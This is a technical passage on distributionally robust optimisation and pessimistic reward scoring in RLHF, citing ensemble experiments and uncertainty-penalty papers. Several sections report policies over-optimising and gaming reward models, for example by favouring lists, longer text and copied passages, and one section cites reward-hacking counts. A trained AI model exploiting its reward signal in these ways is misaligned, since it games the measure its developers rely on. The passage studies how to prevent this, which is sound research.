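Normalising the weights within each batch causes the bias, so the obvious remedy is to normalise them by a running average across steps. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization (2020)* did this for a fixed KL penalty and left the fixed-radius case open. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) solved that case in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* by minimising over the model and τ together.

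Their basic algorithm keeps a moving average s of exp(ℓ/τ). Each new example gets the weight exp(ℓᵢ/τ)/s, so a hard example gets a high weight even if it is the only one in its batch. The gradient for τ estimates ρ − D(Q_τ‖P), where Q_τ is the tilted distribution. Gradient descent therefore lowers τ when the estimated divergence is below ρ and raises it when the divergence is above ρ. A small lower limit on τ keeps the objective smooth.

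For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, the basic algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples to bring the gradient below ε. An accelerated version needs about 1/ε³ but computes gradients at two points per step. For convex losses, restarting the accelerated version gets within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² examples. The batch size can stay constant in all of these, and the computation per step does not depend on the size of the dataset, unlike in older methods that store a separate adversarial weight for every training example.

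The rates omit large constants. If losses are at most C in size and τ is at least τ₀, the bound on the variance contains exp(2C/τ₀), which is about 22,000 for C = 5 and τ₀ = 1. The guarantees also assume a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data, so the moving average has to track a distribution that changes as the policy improves.

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, change the objective instead. They minimise

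α + (τ/κ) E_P[ log(1 + κ exp((ℓ − α)/τ)) ]

over the model and one extra number α, where κ is a small constant (they call it ρ, but it is not a radius). The expectation is now outside the logarithm, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased gradient of this objective. An example's weight is u/(1 + κu), with u = exp((ℓ − α)/τ), and it can never exceed 1/κ. As κ goes to zero, the best α approaches the entropic risk and the weights approach the usual exponential ones.

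In a linear regression of California house prices with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, the method usually reached a lower KL-DRO objective than within-batch weighting for the smaller batches and did about equally well at 1,000. A κ of 0.001 worked best. At 0.1 the approximation was visibly inaccurate, and at 0.00001 training was slow. For policy training with batches of several hundred and a moderate τ, within-batch weighting is probably good enough.

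Low temperatures can also cause numerical overflow. Gladin and colleagues point out that at a temperature of 0.01, exponentiating a value of 0.89 overflows single precision. Within a batch, subtracting the largest loss before exponentiating avoids this without changing the weights. A moving average of raw exponentials can overflow too, so it needs a similar safeguard.

### A fixed τ means a moving radius

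Losses usually change scale during training, so the radius implied by a fixed τ changes too. At τ = 0.5, the weights in the batch of eight have a divergence of 1.64 nats from equal weights. If training halves every loss, the divergence drops to 0.58 nats, and if it halves them again, to 0.12. For small divergences, the implied radius is about σ²/(2τ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the losses, so it falls with the square of σ. A run with a fixed τ can therefore start close to worst-case training and end close to ordinary training.

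Fixing ρ keeps the adversary's strength constant, and τ then shrinks as the losses do. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' proof that the best τ is at most τ₀ + C/ρ. But constant strength can be undesirable late in training, because the examples that still have high losses may be mostly mislabelled, and a fixed radius keeps shifting weight onto them.

In DPO, the policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so every preference pair has the same loss, log 2, and the same weight, whatever τ is. With a fixed τ, the implied radius therefore starts at zero and grows as the losses spread out. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proves its results for a ball of radius ρ, but its algorithm fixes τ, at values from 0.005 to 0.1 in the benchmark runs. At τ = 0.005, a difference of 0.05 between two losses multiplies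 the relative weight by about 22,000. Comparing such a run with a fixed-radius one requires the divergence of the weights over the course of training, which is easy to log.

### Calibrating the radius to sampling error

The best-developed theory for choosing ρ deals with sampling error. P is then the empirical distribution of n examples, and the worry is that another sample would have looked different. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues showed that, with finitely many outcomes, a ball of suitable size gives an upper confidence limit on the true optimal loss, though they could only bound its coverage. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, obtained exact coverage for large samples and general distributions. In the notation used here, their radius is

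ρ = c/(2n),

where c is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. (They state it as c/n, for divergences scaled to be twice as large.) For 95% coverage c is 3.84, so ρ is 1.92/n. The lowest achievable worst-case loss over this ball and the lowest achievable best-case loss then form an interval that contains the true optimal loss with a probability approaching 95%.

A small ball adds about σ√(2ρ) to the mean loss, and with this radius the addition is 1.96σ/√n, the ordinary margin of error. The ball does not have to contain the true distribution. For continuous data it never does, because the true distribution allows outcomes that are missing from the sample, which makes its divergence infinite. The theory requires a large sample and, for exact coverage, a unique best decision. Large neural networks have many equally good parameter settings, so for them the rule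 is at most a guide to the order of magnitude.

This order of magnitude is small. The table translates some radii into more familiar quantities.

| Radius ρ (nats) | Rise in the mean of a normal loss (standard deviations) | Highest share the adversary can give a group that makes up 10% of P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 (95% rule, n ≈ 10,000) | 0.02 | 10.6% |
| 0.01 (95% rule, n ≈ 190) | 0.14 | 14.5% |
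| 0.1 | 0.45 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 69% |

If the share of users asking medical questions rises from 10% in the training data to 50% after deployment, the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the training distribution is 0.51 nats. That is more than 2,000 times the radius that the 95% rule gives for 10,000 examples, because the rule is designed to cover sampling error in the training data, not changes after deployment.

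A statistically calibrated radius also does not account for a systematically wrong objective. Suppose annotators consistently prefer longer answers, whether or not they are better. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons shrinks the radius by a factor of a hundred but leaves the bias unchanged. The ball shrinks towards the wrong distribution, and the confidence interval narrows around the best achievable score on the wrong objective. A calibrated radius is therefore evidence of protection only against the part of over-optimisation that comes from having too few comparisons.

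### Validation and judgement

For shifts other than sampling error, one can train at several radii and pick the one that does best on held-out data. The held-out data have to reflect the shift one is worried about, for example by coming from another group of users or a later month. A random split of the training data will usually favour a small radius, since ordinary training already minimises the average loss on that distribution. For a policy, the validation score also has to come from a better judge than the training reward, such as human labels, because otherwise the radius is tuned to the same errors it is supposed to guard against.

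Without such data, choosing the radius is a matter of judgement, and the last column of the table may be the easiest guide. For example, a group growing from 10% of users to 25% corresponds to a radius of about 0.1. That radius also covers every other reweighting with the same divergence, including many that nobody considers plausible, so the result can still be too cautious.

### A comparison of three radius rules

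Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared several ways of setting the radius by experiment. Their method fits a parametric model to the data, draws a KL ball around the model for each parameter value, and averages the worst cases over the posterior distribution of the parameters. They tried three rules for the radius:

- the estimated KL divergence of the true distribution from the model, so that the ball just reaches the truth;
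- half of that estimate;
- the smallest ball containing some distribution under which the best decision for the observed data is optimal.

One test was a newsvendor problem in which demand followed a truncated normal distribution but was deliberately modelled as exponential. These are the results with 20 observations, averaged over 200 repetitions.

| Rule | Average radius | Mean cost | Variance of cost |
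| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated divergence | 0.34 | 38.6 | 479 |
| Half the estimate | 0.17 | 36.2 | 485 |
| Smallest ball that allows the same decision | 0.03 | 33.2 | 601 |
| No ball (posterior average) | 0 | 32.2 | 833 |
| True distribution known | – | 31.0 | 641 |

Making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution raised the mean cost by 20% compared with using no ball. The smallest-ball rule raised it by only 3% and still cut the variance by more than a quarter. This suggests that a ball can be useful even when it is much too small to contain the true distribution.

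The ranking did not hold in a portfolio problem with five assets and 50 observations. There, the smallest-ball rule gave the largest of the three radii (0.18, against 0.10 for the estimated divergence) and the lowest mean return (0.08, against 0.15 with no ball). The case for halving the estimate is also weaker than Shapiro and colleagues suggest. Their argument approximates the divergence D(Q‖P) by E_Q[Q/P] − 1, which is twice the divergence for nearby distributions. For the urn with 40% red balls, the divergence is 0.020 and the approximation is 0.040. Once corrected, the argument supports using the full estimate.

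Unlike the 1/n rule, the estimated divergence accounts for a wrong model. In a test where the model family included the true distribution, the estimate fell from 0.99 with 5 observations to 0.006 with 1,000, roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the family did not include the true distribution, the estimate would level off at the divergence between that distribution and the closest member of the family. But the estimate compares the model with the data, so it cannot detect any error that is also in the data. It also requires estimating the true density, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method is impractical for distributions over text.

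## Uncertain reward scores in language-model training

A distribution over texts is too large to estimate well, but the score of one response is a single number, and a handful of reward models gives at least a rough distribution for it. Hahami and colleagues take that distribution as the nominal distribution P and replace the reward model's single score with the pessimistic effective reward

r̃(x,y) = −τ log E_P[exp(−r/τ)].

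The paper presents theory but no training experiments. Other work has tested whether this kind of pessimism improves a policy, mostly using simpler rules that are special cases or approximations of the formula.

### Putting the score into the RLHF objective

The pessimistic effective reward depends on the prompt and the response but not on the policy, so it can simply take the place of the ordinary reward:

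maximise E[r̃(x,y)] − β D(π‖π_ref).

Each of the K reward models in an ensemble scores every sampled response. The reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses r̃, computed from a response's K scores, as the reward and needs no other change. The best policy is again proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r̃(x,y)/β).

Response A, introduced earlier, scores +1 under eight of ten reward models and −1 under the other two. Response B scores 0.5 under all ten. A has the higher mean score, 0.6 against 0.5, but B scores higher on the KL-robust objective when τ is below about 3.6. Even a weak adversary can remove A's lead in the mean. Raising the combined weight of the two models that score A at −1 from 20% to 25% lowers A's mean to 0.5, and the new weights have a KL divergence of only 0.007 nats from the original ones.

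### The same formula with the opposite sign

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, which has no adversary. It uses a view of reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. Define an event O, "this response is optimal", and let its probability given a score r be exp(r/β), after shifting all scores so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging over the uncertain score gives O a probability of E_P[exp(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior over responses, then gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) E_P[exp(r/β)]. This is the best policy for the effective reward

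β log E_P[exp(r/β)].

By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the mean score, so uncertainty now raises a response's value. For a normal score it is μ + σ²/(2β), which is the pessimistic value with the sign of the variance term flipped. At β = 1, response A's value is 0.81, above its mean score of 0.6.

The Bayesian approach favours uncertain responses because it treats exp(r/β) as a probability and averages it over P. Averaging the RLHF objective itself over P gives the plain mean instead, because the objective is linear in the reward. Someone who trusts P and wants the highest expected reward would therefore use the mean score. Optimism about uncertain responses makes sense for exploration, where people will label the responses the policy tries and so correct the reward model. With a fixed reward model, nobody corrects the scores of overrated responses, and optimism pushes the policy toward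 them.

When τ = β, the pessimistic, mean and optimistic scores differ only in the kind of average they use. Training on reward model i alone multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(rᵢ/β), before normalisation. With the whole ensemble, the optimistic score multiplies it by the arithmetic mean of these factors, the mean score by their geometric mean, and the pessimistic score by their harmonic mean. A single small factor sharply lowers a harmonic mean, so a few reward models that score a response very low can bring its probability close to zero under the pessimistic policy.

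### Three ensemble rules as special cases

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three heuristics for combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues recover all three from the pessimistic effective reward, r̃. It approaches the mean as τ goes to infinity and the minimum as τ goes to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2τ). For an ensemble of K models, r̃ exceeds the minimum by at most τ log K.

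*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tests a fourth rule, the mean minus one standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, this equals the worst-case mean over a KL ball of radius ρ = 0.5 nats, because the worst case lowers the mean by σ√(2ρ), which equals σ when ρ = 0.5. The paper also tests the median, which no value of τ reproduces.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal, because the policy divides score differences by β before exponentiating them. In the table, β = 0.1 and the reference policy writes A and B equally often.

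| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic, temperature 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | A is 22 times as likely as B |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | A is 2.7 times as likely |
| Pessimistic, τ = 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | A is 1.4 times as likely |
| Pessimistic, τ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | B is 25 times as likely |
| Pessimistic, τ = 0.1 | −0.84 | 0.50 | B is 650,000 times as likely |
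| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.50 | B is 3.3 million times as likely |
| Variance rule, τ = 0.1 | −2.60 | 0.50 | B is 29 trillion times as likely |

The variance rule gives A a value of −2.6, which is below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over those scores could justify such a value. They are right if the ten models are the only candidates. But if the ten are a sample from a larger population of reward models, an unsampled model might score A even lower, and −2.6 is exactly the right value for a normal distribution with A's mean and variance. A's scores don't look normal because they fall into two clusters, but this would be hard to see with five models instead of ten.

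### Estimating the value from a few models

When the ensemble is a sample, both ways of computing r̃ have errors. Putting the K scores directly into the exponential formula gives a result that is not pessimistic enough on average, as with small training batches. This error grows with σ/τ, and at a low τ the estimate depends almost entirely on the lowest score. The variance rule, with the variance estimated from the same K scores, is right on average for normal scores, but the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/(K−1)). That is 71% for five models, and reducing it to 20% would take 51.

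Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default, because a small ensemble gives even worse estimates of skewness and the other higher cumulants. The recommendation seems sound when τ is at least as large as the spread of the scores. At lower temperatures the rule can give values far below every score in the ensemble. For response A this starts at τ = 0.2.

### Should τ equal β?

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty τ equal to the policy's penalty β for simplicity. The variance coefficient then becomes 1/(2β), which leaves one fewer setting to tune.

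The settings that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.01 in their reinforcement-learning runs, are far from this rule. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1, a hundred times β, and the rule would have required λ = 50. With λ = 50, response A would score −31.4. The exact formula at τ = 0.01 gives −0.98, which is practically the minimum. So at the small β that practitioners often use, tying τ to β makes the penalty far too large or, with the exact formula, practically reproduces the minimum rule, which did worse than the mean in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' comparisons.

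If the nominal distribution is reasonably good, lowering τ along with β counts the same risk twice. A policy with a smaller β moves further from the reference policy, into regions where the reward model is less reliable, which could be a reason to lower τ. But the distribution's spread already grows in those regions, and the deduction grows with it.

The penalties β and τ can also be in different units. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the trainer samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. The penalty β then applies to standardised scores, while the penalty τ for an adversary acting on the raw scores is in raw units. Setting τ = β would therefore equate values on two different scales. Hahami and colleagues mention a more general choice, τ = cβ, in which c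 expresses the desired degree of pessimism. This is sensible, but c then needs tuning just as λ did.

### Where the spread of scores comes from

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so the nominal distribution P puts all its probability on that score. KL-DRO on scores can only shift probability among scores that already have positive probability under P, because any Q that allows another score has infinite divergence from P. A KL ball around a single deterministic reward model therefore contains only that model, whatever its radius, and r̃ equals r at every τ.

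*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models from ETH Zurich, lists the common ways to estimate uncertainty in reward scores. The most popular is an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds and sometimes in their training data. Training and running several copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many ensembles share one language model and differ only in a small network on top, or in low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model.

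A Bayesian reward model needs only one network. Let z be the list of d numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and response, and let the reward be w·z, for a list of weights w. With a normal distribution over w, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the score of each response is also normal, and its pessimistic effective reward is exactly

m·z − zᵀΣz/(2τ).

Computing the variance zᵀΣz takes one pass through the network and about d² multiplications. The variance is large when the response differs from the training comparisons in a direction on which they gave little information. However, this type of model represents only uncertainty about w, so if the representation z leaves out the difference between a good answer and a flattering one, the variance will not reveal the omission.

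Other reward models predict a mean and a variance for each response, where the variance describes how much annotators disagree. More data will not remove this disagreement. Suppose 60% of people love a joke and 40% hate it, and the reward model has estimated these shares perfectly. Pessimistic scoring still lowers the joke's reward, even though the estimate has no error. A developer may want this penalty, but it protects people with minority tastes rather than preventing over-optimisation.

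### One adversary or one for each response

The formula of Hahami and colleagues uses a separate adversary for each response. For response A, the adversary can put most of the weight on the two dissenting models, and for another response it can put the weight on two different models. But if the true reward is one of the candidate reward functions, the same function has to apply to every response. A joint adversary satisfies this constraint because it chooses a single distribution Q over whole reward functions.

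The separate adversaries are always at least as pessimistic, and the proof takes one line. For any policy π and any distribution Q over reward functions,

E_Q[E_π[r(y)]] + τD(Q‖P) = E_π[ E_Q[r(y)] + τD(Q‖P) ] ≥ E_π[ r̃(y) ],

because r̃(y) is the lowest value that the bracket can take for that y. Since this holds for every Q, it holds for the joint adversary's best choice. The same argument covers balls of a fixed radius, since each separate adversary is free to copy the joint one. The two values are equal when the same Q is worst for every response that the policy writes.

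Training with a joint adversary can favour a different policy from training with separate adversaries. For example, one reward model might score response C at +1 and response D at −1, while another scores them the other way round. A policy that produces each response half the time averages zero under both models, so a joint adversary cannot lower its value. With separate adversaries at τ = 1, C and D each have a value of −0.43. If both models score a third response at −0.2, training favours that response with separate adversaries and the mixture of C and D with a joint adversary.

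The gap between separate and joint adversaries can be large when there are many responses. Suppose a policy spreads its probability equally over 100 responses whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. At a radius of 0.5 nats, separate adversaries subtract 1 from the policy's value and a joint adversary subtracts 0.1. If all 100 responses share one error, both subtract 1. Over-optimisation is usually closer to the second case, because it concentrates the policy on responses with a common feature that the reward model overrates. The extra pessimism of separate adversaries may therefore be smaller in practice than the first calculation implies.

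*Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Xia, Liu and Lisser, 2023) uses a joint adversary in a small decision process with known transitions. The adversary can choose any distribution in a KL ball of radius ρ around P, the joint distribution of all the rewards r. If d lists how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, the worst case over that ball is the largest value over τ of −τ log E_P[exp(−d·r/τ)] − τρ. The policy appears inside the exponential, so no fixed score for each response can express this objective. Applying it to a language model would require tracking the policy's average score under each reward model i and repeatedly updating that model's weight in proportion to P(i) exp(−E_π[rᵢ]/τ). Separate adversaries are popular mainly because they avoid this tracking and reweighting.

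Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) prove in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* that the true rewards of all the responses to a prompt lie, with high probability, in an ellipsoid around the estimates. They then replace the ellipsoid with an interval r ± κ for each response, where r is the estimated reward and κ is how far the ellipsoid extends from it for that response. A separate adversary for each response sets its reward to the lowest value, r − κ, and the policy becomes proportional to π_ref exp((r − κ)/β). Responses that annotators have rarely compared get a large κ. The intervals allow combinations of rewards that the ellipsoid rules out, such as every response having its lowest value at once, so the method is more pessimistic than the statistical result requires.

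### Ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. Each proxy model usually had 44 million parameters. In half the experiments they flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

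The first experiment tested selection without training the policy, by sampling up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% with clean labels. The minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

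In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small policy penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 for the same effect, which lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, policies trained with the variance rule beat those trained on single models 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the mean.

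Under the mean rule with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times during training, as the policy moved toward responses that some of the models overrated. The variance rule's penalty, at λ = 0.1, limited this growth to 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether such ensembles are diverse enough. For two of their three tasks, they used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differ in pretraining with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model. It covers the 3-billion-parameter models, with each response selected from 64 summaries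 or 32 dialogue replies.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning differs | Summaries, pretraining differs | Dialogue, fine-tuning differs | Dialogue, pretraining differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Single model (average) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

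The mean is the best rule in every column. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from averaging, and making its members more diverse helped more than making the rule more pessimistic. In these selection tests, pessimistic rules slightly outperformed the mean only on summaries at the smaller model sizes.

Two differences may explain why pessimism looked more effective in Coste and colleagues' experiments than in Eisenstein and colleagues'. Coste and colleagues used mostly much smaller reward models and deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the ensemble members had more independent errors that pessimism could reduce. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results with a larger reward model trained on the same data as their ensembles. It probably shared some of the ensembles' errors, and may not have penalised a policy for exploiting them. Their second evaluation, with a separate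 language model as the judge, detected more over-optimisation.

The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning. In the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, loosening β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judged reward from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model. For the ensemble with different pretraining, it fell from 1.75 to 1.22 under the mean and from 1.70 to 0.64 under the pessimistic rule, the mean minus one standard deviation. The pessimistic rule did worse than the mean here, and neither prevented over-optimisation. With the largest reward models at β = 0.01, the mean reached 2.65 and the pessimistic rule 2.69, against 2.25 for a single model.

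Combining scores also requires a common zero point. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, each reward model's scores for a prompt can include an arbitrary constant. These constants do not change how the mean score ranks responses to that prompt. But if one model's constant is very low, that model supplies the minimum for every response, and taking the minimum is the same as using that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero. The variance rule and the exponential formula need a similar correction because the constants also change the spread of the scores.

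### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of over-optimisation that no ensemble prevented. In each case, the members of the ensemble rewarded the same feature. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

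Pessimism cannot correct an error that all the reward models share. The score from model i can be written as the true reward, plus a shared error b(y), plus an error specific to that model. The ensemble's spread reflects only the model-specific errors, so a larger ensemble or a lower τ addresses those and leaves b(y) unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for averaged rewards, showing that training converges to the best policy for the biased mean as the ensemble grows.

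Pessimism can even make a shared error more damaging. Response B beat response A because all ten models gave it similar scores, but those scores don't show whether the models are right about B or all overrate it. By penalising disagreement, the adversary moves the policy toward responses that the models score alike, including those they all get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but too little of it far from the training data, where their members extrapolate in the same way. Over-optimisation moves the policy into these regions far from the data.

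### Calibration

Even without shared errors, the deduction is useful only if the spread matches the size of the actual errors. Hahami and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training labels. Each comparison becomes one hard label, so the usual Bradley–Terry loss treats a pair that 51% of people would order one way the same as a pair on which 99% agree. Hahami and colleagues suggest keeping a record of how confident each annotator is and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and the stated probability.

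If every standard deviation from an ensemble is half its true value, the deduction is four times too small, and dividing τ by four corrects it exactly for normal scores. Tuning τ or λ on held-out judgements can therefore correct a uniform miscalibration, but not an ensemble that is overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones. Hahami and colleagues suspect that this correction is part of why a free λ works. Tying τ to β prevents the correction, which is a good argument against doing so.

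*RewardUQ* measures calibration on preferences. It turns the upper and lower limits of two scores into limits on the probability that people prefer one response to the other, and checks these against people's actual choices. It also counts how often a model is confident and wrong, meaning that the two score intervals do not overlap but the order is incorrect. The language model's size and initialisation mattered most in the comparison, and starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling would have improved much of the earlier work. The comparison included no reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much a policy gains from better calibration. Any test based on preferences can verify only the uncertainty about the difference between two scores, whereas the pessimistic effective reward uses the uncertainty about each score separately.

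### Recent tests of uncertainty penalties

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 penalise uncertain rewards, though none of those below uses the exponential formula. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report the clearest numerical results in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then used its prediction error as a penalty, since a large error suggests that a response is unusual. This penalty can flag an unusual response even when every reward model in an ensemble would score it highly. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and chose the one with the highest score after the penalty.

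| Method, with 512 samples | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH-500) | Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On grade-school maths, the reward model's accuracy had peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples, so the penalty more than recovered the accuracy lost to over-optimisation. But choosing the most typical answer, without a reward model, did nearly as well on that test and better on the other two, so much of the gain apparently came from ignoring a poor reward model. The experiment also selected among finished answers, whereas a policy in training might learn to produce typical-looking answers that the reward model overrates.

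Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea during training. Their reward model compresses each response into the few features it needs to predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting policy's responses in this feature space, so Miao and colleagues penalise that distance. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning in the feature space. The method is closely connected to KL-DRO because the variance zᵀΣz in the Bayesian reward model is also a squared distance, in which directions with little data count for more.

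Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, address the problem that one inflated reward score can distort a GRPO training step, which compares each response's score with the group's mean. In their example, a reward model scores four responses to a request for a brief tip. It gives 20 points to a long, repetitive response full of bold type and 8 to a good, brief one. The group's mean is 9, so the training step discourages the good response and strongly encourages the bad one. Their own reward model predicts a range for each score, and they give responses with a wide range less influence on the training step. They report less over-optimisation than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

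Giving a response no influence is milder than marking it down, because training then neither encourages nor discourages it. The guarantee that the ranges contain the true reward assumes that the policy's responses resemble the data used to calibrate the ranges. Training gradually breaks this assumption, and over-optimisation occurs where the assumption fails.

The remaining results provide less evidence about language models. Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among simulated annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but its experiments used grid worlds and simulated robots. Ahmed and colleagues tested a language model with half a billion parameters by reweighting its outputs after DPO training. Its accuracy in predicting human preferences stayed at 0.58,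 with a confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.67. In their grid world, where some actions were risky and had few comparisons, the robust policy earned 6.9% more than DPO and violated safety constraints 73% less often.

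## What a KL penalty on the policy protects against

Unlike pessimistic scoring, the policy KL penalty, βD(π‖π_ref), doesn't need an estimate of how uncertain each reward is, and most RLHF runs already include it. Several papers prove that this penalty makes a policy robust to an adversary who alters the rewards. But the changes this adversary can make depend only on β and the reference policy, so how useful this protection is depends on how real reward errors are distributed.

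### The adversary behind the penalty

Fix a prompt, and let an adversary subtract an amount Δr(y) from the reward of each response y. A negative Δr raises the reward. The adversary may choose any Δr that satisfies

E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1,

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. Then, for every policy π,

E_π[r] − βD(π‖π_ref) = min over allowed Δr of E_π[r − Δr].

Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case reward with no penalty.

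To prove this, define q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δr(y)/β). The constraint on Δr means that q sums to at most 1. Since Δr = β log(q/π_ref), the average subtraction is

E_π[Δr] = βD(π‖π_ref) − βE_π[log(π/q)].

The last average cannot be negative, for the same reason that a KL divergence cannot. So the adversary can subtract at most βD(π‖π_ref) on average, and achieves this by setting q = π, which gives

Δr = β log(π/π_ref).

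The adversary lowers the reward of responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and raises the reward of those that are less likely. This is an instance of convex duality, which describes a convex function by the straight lines that lie below it. Here the function is the penalty, and each allowed Δr gives one line, E_π[Δr].

The best policy is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Against this policy, the adversary subtracts r − β log Z from the reward, so every response has the same modified reward, β log Z. Moving probability from one response to another then doesn't increase the expected modified reward.

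In KL-DRO, the adversary chooses a probability distribution and is penalised for its divergence from P. Here, the penalty applies to the policy's choice of distribution, and the adversary chooses the rewards. The exponential weights therefore favour high rewards instead of low ones.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose the reference policy takes each of two actions half the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The table shows the adversary's best response to four policies.

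| Probabilities of the two actions | Average reward | Adversary's subtractions | Modified rewards | Worst-case average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.38, −0.62 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.59, −1.61 | 0.41, 1.61 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.69, −∞ | 0.31, +∞ | 0.31 |

KL-penalised training finds the second policy. A policy that always takes the first action has a higher average reward but a much lower worst case. The adversary can subtract reward from the first action and offset this by adding any amount to the action the policy never takes, which doesn't raise the policy's expected reward.

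### How the result developed

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved the result for a single decision. They modelled agents with limited computing power using a KL penalty for changing a prior policy. Their adversary reduces the agent's payoffs and incurs an exponential penalty for the reductions, instead of facing a fixed constraint. They also proved that the adversary's best strategy makes all net payoffs equal, as in a Nash equilibrium where each player is indifferent among the actions it mixes.

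Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to sequences of decisions and to any concave objective, including some used in imitation learning. They proved that the regularised policy is also optimal for the worst-case reward. With a KL penalty, the worst-case reward for an action in state s has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V is a value for each state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Every policy earns the same total under a reward of this form, so the optimality result is weaker than it sounds. In the two-action example, any policy is optimal once both rewards are 0.62.

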